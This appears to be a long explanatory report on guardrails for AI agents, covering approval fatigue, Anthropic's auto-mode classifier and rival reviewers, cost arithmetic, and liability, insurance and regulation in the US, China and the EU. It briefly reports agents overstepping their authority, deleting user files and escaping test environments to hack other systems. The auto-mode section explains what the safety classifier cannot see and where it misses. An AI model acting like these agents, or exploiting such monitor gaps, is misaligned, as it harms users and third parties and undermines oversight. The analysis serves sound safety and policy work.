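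More prompts can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who reads the first 25 prompts perfectly and then becomes steadily less careful. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and did not fit the fatigue curve to data from real reviewers.

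### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It began making auto mode the default in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in newer versions.

Auto mode skips the classifier for some actions, including reading and searching, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse. The classifier checks almost everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

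The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because they might contain hidden instructions. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

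A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons through the same information and can overrule it. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
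| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

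When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach, so it usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and prompts the user.

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. It let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Everyday requests are often clearer, so 81% isn't an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. But "clean up my inbox" is the sort of ambiguous request that auto mode handled badly.

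Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Simon Willison, a software developer, wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, a security researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in a handful of trials, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

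Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has built a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a small model that can open files in the project before it decides, which helps when a harmless-looking command runs a script. Cursor's engineers tested it on 6,122 labeled actions from their own work, plus invented dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly and tightened the rules where the reviewer's decision changed between runs.

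Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 4% includes dangerous actions that the reviewer was right to block, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. Cursor doesn't report what share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses, and a low block rate could mean that it approves too much. Both companies are reporting on their own products, though Anthropic did publish a figure that makes its product look imperfect.

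*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent reviews only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary.

All these reviewers decide before anyone knows what the action will do. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which instead runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of the effects, and then keeps or discards the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version. The reviewing model blocked 62% of the harmless versions without the report and 1% with it. With the report, 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Under auto mode, 63% did, but the researchers had replaced Anthropic's classifier with another company's model, so that figure doesn't describe the shipped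 product.

A typical approval by Caper took 3.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the model's judgment. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. It could check the script that sorts the user's attachments, but it couldn't safely test a deletion on the mail server.

### A thousand actions, ten of them harmful

The published rates allow a rough comparison of these approaches. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Assume a person needs a minute to deal with each action a classifier blocks. This is probably an overestimate, since the agent often finds another route by itself.

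| How someone checks the actions | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 990) | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | None |
| A person approves each one, with the error rates of Yan's participants | 6.0 | 58 | 132 minutes |
| A person approves each one, with the miss rate of Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | Unknown | 132 minutes |
| Anthropic's first pass alone | 9.3 | 84 | 94 minutes |
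| Both passes | 8.3 | 4 | 12 minutes |

Manual approval also makes all 1,000 actions wait for a person. An agent running overnight stops at the first prompt and waits until morning. Automated checks cause shorter delays, but at Caper's 3.2 seconds per command, 1,000 commands would take an extra 53 minutes.

Adding the second pass lets through one more harmful action and saves about 81 minutes of human time. At $1 a minute, the second pass is worth having only if a harmful action costs less than about $78. The payment agent's mistakes cost $500 each, so its owner should prefer the stricter first pass alone, despite its 84 wrong blocks.

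Most agents probably attempt something harmful less often than once in 100 actions. The break-even cost rises to about $780 if they do so once in 1,000 actions, and to about $7,800 if once in 10,000. The same classifier setting could therefore suit a programmer whose agent rarely does anything dangerous but be too lenient for a bank.

The table assumes that a blocked action stays blocked. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven unwanted ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If users did the same with the 8.3 harmful actions that both passes catch, only about 4.5 would be stopped. This is a reason to send a blocked action back to the agent before asking the user, as Anthropic and Cursor do, and to not let the user approve some actions with a click. Anthropic now treats sending secrets to outsiders this way, so users who want to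 do it have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The rates in the table come from different people and different kinds of harm, so small differences between the rows mean little. On ambiguous requests like those of Ji and colleagues, auto mode would have stopped about two of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly blocked nearly 200 harmless ones. The owner would have been better off with narrower permissions.

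### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

IMDA's case study shows how many restrictions a cautious organization might put on OpenClaw. It draws on the experience of two Singaporean government agencies and five companies, including Microsoft, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Grab. IMDA doesn't specify which organization tried which safeguards, and it reports no measurements of how well the safeguards worked.

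Together, the contributors advise running OpenClaw on a separate device, with its own accounts, and splitting the work among several agents with narrow jobs. An agent should never hold a real password. It should send a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real credential for that one request. If the agent behaves strangely, its owner should rebuild it from a clean copy, because a bad instruction stored in its memory could survive a restart.

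IMDA also recommends testing guardrails by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do. One suggested test would have been useful to Luo, the consultant who lost his client reports. The tester tells OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checks that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before it deletes anything. The tester should also refuse approval and see what the agent does next.

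Much of this advice conflicts with the reasons people installed OpenClaw. IMDA advises against giving it sensitive data or putting it on a main work computer, but most people's inboxes are full of such data. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, but asks that they take the risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

Guardrails also made agents less useful in tests. On 682 programming tasks with built-in hazards, Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Some users remove guardrails that get in their way. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

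Anthropic and its customers say that guardrails make agents more useful because people can leave them unsupervised for longer. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, since the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have results ready to review by morning.

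Anthropic reports that among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes, though the keenest programmers may also have been the first to switch it on. Most of the researchers behind YoloFS work at universities, but one is at Microsoft, which sells a coding agent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with it, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less. Staging barely reduces an agent's usefulness because it lets the agent do almost anything and delays only when its changes become final.

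Letting an agent work unattended for longer can also cancel out the safety a guardrail adds. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, a user who lets the agent take six times as many actions ends up with about as much harm as before the classifier was added. Access can grow too. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The classifier's misses add up as the agent does more, but an agent whose credentials don't permit deletion can't delete messages however long it works on the inbox.

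## Law, insurance and regulation: who pays when an agent fails

A firm will pay for guardrails only if they save it more than they cost, but the firm that runs an agent often isn't the one that loses money when the agent fails. The payment agent in the theory section was right 95% of the time, and each wrong payment cost $500 to sort out. Suppose the firm bears only $50 of that, and the other $450 falls on suppliers who go unpaid and strangers who receive somebody else's invoice. None of them had any say in how the firm checks its agent.

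### When the firm bears a tenth of the loss

The firm can run the agent unchecked, buy a $1 check that catches 60% of failures, or buy a $3 check that catches 90%. This is what each choice costs per payment, on average, including the price of the check:

| Check | Cost to a firm that bears all $500 | Cost to a firm that bears $50 | Cost to everyone else if the firm bears $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25.00 | $2.50 | $22.50 |
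| $1, catches 60% | $11.00 | $2.00 | $9.00 |
| $3, catches 90% | $5.50 | $3.25 | $2.25 |

A firm that bears the whole loss buys the $3 check, while a firm that bears only $50 of it buys the $1 check, which saves the firm $1.25 per payment and costs other people $6.75. The second firm still checks its payments, so it isn't reckless, but it spends less on checking than it would if all the losses were its own.

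The law could change this by making the firm bear about $133 of the $500 cost of each failure. Above that amount, the better check pays for itself, because it costs $2 more per payment and stops another 15 failures in every 1,000 payments.

The same gap affects which agent the firm buys. Suppose a rival agent gets 99% of payments right but costs $4 per task to run instead of $1. If the firm uses the best check for each agent, it earns 30 cents more per payment with the rival when it bears the full $500 loss, but 70 cents more with the cheaper agent when it bears only $50. In the second case, the developer of the more reliable agent loses the sale even though the buyer knows exactly how reliable it is. This weakens the premise that developers will supply reliability because buyers want it.

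The firm bears some of the $450 even when the law doesn't require it to. A supplier it has paid late three times may ask for payment in advance, and a customer may leave. But a stranger whose bank details the agent sent to the wrong address has no such leverage.

### What a chatbot cost Air Canada

Courts can also make the firm pay. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and then applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. The chatbot had linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

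Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars. Of that, $650.88 was for the overpriced tickets and the rest was interest and fees. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

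The ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it is a small-claims decision, which other courts don't have to follow. It also concerned misleading advice, which Moffatt had to show was reasonable to rely on and had been relied on. A supplier whom an agent fails to pay hasn't relied on anything the agent wrote and would need a different legal argument. Air Canada also tried to defend itself with its contract terms, but the tribunal rejected that defense because the airline never submitted them as evidence. A company that submits well-drafted terms might do better.

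The case also shows how customers can be left with much of the loss. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months and received a decision 15 months after the first booking. If only one misled passenger in ten pursued a claim that far, the airline would pay for little more than a tenth of the overcharges, roughly the share the firm bears in the payment example.

### Careless failures and all failures

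Moffatt won because the airline had been negligent. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable for the failures that still occur. If a court decided that reasonable care meant the $3 check, the firm would buy it to avoid liability but would have no legal reason to buy anything better.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for every failure, however careful it was. With the $3 check, it would still expect to lose $2.50 per payment, so it would spend up to that much more to remove the remaining failures. The court also wouldn't have to work out which checks a careful firm would have used, which is hard when the models change every few months. But a firm that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may give up an agent that was worth having.

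The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a strict liability bill for American states to copy. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. But the bill covers only catastrophic harms from the most capable ("frontier") models, so a lost folder or a misdirected payment would still fall under existing rules.

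Companies can undo liability rules by contract. A developer might require every customer to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. A small importer that signs such a contract pays for flaws in a model it can't inspect or retrain. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such clauses, along with liability waivers and forced arbitration. It would also allow class actions, which matter for agents because many failures are too small for one victim to pursue alone.

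Developers aren't always the ones who can most easily prevent a failure, though. If an agent wipes a live database, the customer could probably have prevented it easily by withholding access, while the developer would have had to make the model act correctly every time. A companion bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers (the firms that put an agent to use) jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm. A victim could then collect from whichever has money and leave them to argue over the shares. That would help someone robbed by a malicious OpenClaw skill whose author is anonymous.

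The product liability bill treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would have to decide whether a harness counts as an alteration. A harness can change an agent's behavior a great deal, as the comparison of OpenClaw and KimiClaw showed. But developers can foresee that someone will put their models in a harness, because they sell access for that purpose.

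### Bills in Washington and the states

American lawmakers were retreating from liability in 2025. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills dropped such provisions and emphasized transparency. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models' training and specifications, VentureBeat (2025) reported. The disclosures might have helped buyers choose an agent, but the shield would have left victims to bear more of the loss.

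By the autumn of 2026 Congress was again considering AI liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is the legal foundation of a negligence claim, and let Washington block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

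The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that bears most directly on agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent built on a developer's model broke into a stranger's computer, the stranger could seek compensation from the developer. Luo, the consultant who lost his client reports, probably couldn't, because he was using the agent himself.

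That limit makes some economic sense, because a user can refuse to buy a bad agent, restrict its permissions or keep backups, and a stranger cannot. But that reasoning holds only if users know what they are buying, and many people who installed OpenClaw did not.

The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasizes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, which is the opposite of what the Senate negotiators wanted. Another sponsor, Don Beyer, was still asking experts for input on the text. None of these federal bills had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they can't explain anything developers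 have done so far.

### What an insurer would need to know

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sorts approaches to liability for agents into deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims. Insurance could contribute to all three, because an insurer can charge careless firms more and pay their victims.

Insurance improves agents only if the premium depends on the guardrails. Suppose a firm is liable for the full $500 and buys insurance priced at 20% above the expected loss. The premium is $12 per payment with the $1 check and $3 with the $3 check, so the firm saves $9 in premiums by spending $2 more on checking. If the insurer charges every customer the same premium, better checks save the firm nothing. A deductible would restore only part of the incentive. A firm that paid the first $100 of each loss would buy the $1 check but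 not the $3 one.

To set the right premium, an insurer needs to know an agent's failure rate per task. It can't get that from incident reports, as the history of OpenClaw showed, and a new model or a changed permission can make old figures useless. An insurer of agents might have six months of claims from a model that its customers have already replaced, whereas a car insurer has decades of claims from cars that change little from year to year.

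Insurers also face the risk that a fault in a shared model will cause many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and will seldom see more than 130. If all the firms use the same model, and the danger is a bad update that hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. The average is still $5 million a year, but a $500 million payout would bankrupt a small insurer.

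An insurer that can't tell these situations apart has good reason to exclude losses caused by AI. A rich firm without cover then bears its own losses, so it has a strong reason to be careful. But an importer with $10,000 in assets can't lose more than $10,000, even if its agent causes $50,000 of damage, so it has too little reason to be careful and its victims go mostly unpaid. Requiring insurance would deal with both problems if insurers were willing to sell it.

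### China's warnings and subsidies

Chinese officials have focused on how people use agents and said much less about who pays when one fails. Even before OpenClaw appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) cautioned government bodies against adopting AI models haphazardly and urged lower-level governments to use the same systems as higher-level ones.

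On 10 March 2026, as OpenClaw was spreading fast, China's computer emergency response center issued an alert about the program's weak default settings. The center warned of malicious plugins, hidden instructions on web pages, and agents that misunderstand a request and delete important email (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

The same week, the central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which cites Bloomberg. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines telling everyone else to run the latest official version, grant the fewest possible permissions, keep the logs on and avoid skills that ask for passwords. It also warned that connecting OpenClaw to messaging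 apps could give it too much power to read, change and delete files. Tencent's QClaw, then only days old, depended on that kind of connection.

The curb on state bodies looks like regulation, but the state was also acting as a cautious employer that decides what may run on its own computers. It therefore supports the premise that buyers with a lot to lose want control. So do the banks. Bank employees told Yicai, the outlet that published Liao and Chen's report, that internal networks strictly limited tools like OpenClaw. Some brokerages were trying it, but for organizing data, writing reports and automating research on trading strategies, where somebody can look at the result before any money moves. (Financial firms are also heavily regulated, so their caution isn't purely commercial.)

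Local governments were meanwhile subsidizing use of the same program, OpenClaw. Hefei's high-tech zone offered computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for OpenClaw projects, and Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to four million yuan for demonstration projects. The vouchers make agents cheaper to run but don't change how much a failure costs or who pays for it, so they make every use slightly more attractive, including the riskiest. Officials could have required a sandbox or an outside security test as a condition of the money, so that the subsidy also paid for guardrails.

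### What the May 2026 policy requires

On 8 May three Chinese agencies issued a national policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of the AI+ push. The policy sets strict-sounding baseline demands for safety and reliability ("bottom-line requirements" in Sinocism's translation), but most of the verbs that follow are "encourage", "explore" and "improve".

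The nineteen application scenarios mainly list tasks the government would like agents to do. Two are in research, five in industry, three in consumption, four in public welfare and five in social governance. The tasks range from adjusting factory schedules to running public tenders. In finance, for example, the government wants agents that can detect card fraud and predict loan defaults, but the scenario sets no limit on how often they may be wrong.

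The security section contains the more restrictive provisions. The agencies want developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions it may make alone. They don't say which group particular actions, such as deleting a file, belong to. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require filings, tests and product recalls, in line with existing laws and standards. For office work, which would include Luo's lost reports, and for entertainment, the agencies rely mostly on self-assessment and platform rules.

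The policy sets no fines and no starting date. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it "high-level", and the firmest obligations come from other rules. The law firm Reed Smith warns multinationals that deploying agents in China can expose them to risk under existing laws. Caixin Global lists mandatory safety assessments, algorithm filings and content labels among Chinese regulators' existing tools, and contrasts them with American federal policy, which relies on voluntary cooperation. California and New York, however, do require safety frameworks for frontier models. By July the lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, saw a shift from broad principles toward more detailed, operational rules.

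The May policy mostly leaves compensation to contracts. It directs regulators to guide platforms toward "fair and reasonable" user agreements that define each side's rights and responsibilities. A platform that writes its own agreement has an interest in making the user bear most of the $500 loss, and the people who receive misdirected payments never sign the agreement.

Geopolitechs expects the policy to matter commercially anyway. In finance, health care or energy, companies will be less able to compete on model capability alone, because they will also need test results, outside evaluations and records of what their agents did. If regulators follow through, developers will have a reason to make agents reliable even if customers don't recognize reliability. Regulators have promised much less for ordinary office software.

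### Europe's power over models

European regulators can act against the developer of a model as well as the company that deploys it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risks in frontier AI development, explains that the EU's AI Act imposes obligations on general-purpose models according to their computing power and capabilities, because such models can be dangerous whatever their intended use. China's May policy sorts agents mainly by where people use them. The European approach is therefore better suited to concerns about a race for capability, and the Chinese one to concerns about an agent that mishandles payments.

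Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. If it expected a one-in-ten chance of that fine, it would spend up to €30 million to avoid it, even if its customers didn't care.

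The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The owners of those systems hadn't chosen to use the agents, so dissatisfied customers alone would have put little pressure on the companies to prevent the hacking. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's reach. If they're right, Europe's strongest powers over models may not cover some of the most dangerous things companies do with them before release.

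A fine also doesn't compensate the people harmed. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes an attempt to address this. Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, and the Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 but later withdrew it.

### Correcting the market or building trust

All this activity can be read as a sign that markets supply too few guardrails and governments have to make up the shortfall. Jacobs takes this view when she says that no industry gets to police itself. The existence of a rule is weak evidence for this view, because legislators also regulate out of fear or to win votes. The arithmetic is better evidence, because it shows that even a well-informed and profitable firm will choose too few checks when strangers bear most of the loss. A more capable model doesn't change that unless it hardly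 ever fails.

On the other view, early rules help the industry because people won't hand over their files and money until they trust agents. *Catastrophic Liability* makes a version of this case. It draws on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation gives responsible developers a competitive advantage and reduces their exposure to lawsuits. Developers may still need a rule to make them do it, because the only company to publish its failures would look worse than rivals that hide theirs, so each waits for the others.

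China's plans for outside testing could help with the same problem. The May policy calls for test results that users can consult when they choose an agent, and a state-backed research academy said in March that it would begin trials of trustworthiness standards on tools like OpenClaw. Without reliable results, official warnings can lead people to choose badly. The alerts about OpenClaw, for example, reportedly led users to commercial versions that also had serious weaknesses.

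There's little direct evidence that rules increase adoption. OpenClaw spread widely in China before Beijing had a policy for agents, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that adoption was still outpacing the country's fast-moving regulators. Unlike hobbyists, banks and hospitals have held back, perhaps because trust matters more to them.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different market failures. Published test results help a buyer who would pay for a more reliable agent but can't recognize one. But they don't give a buyer a reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. The firm that bears only $50 of the $500 loss from each failure would still buy the cheaper agent, even after reading an accurate certificate for the 99% agent.
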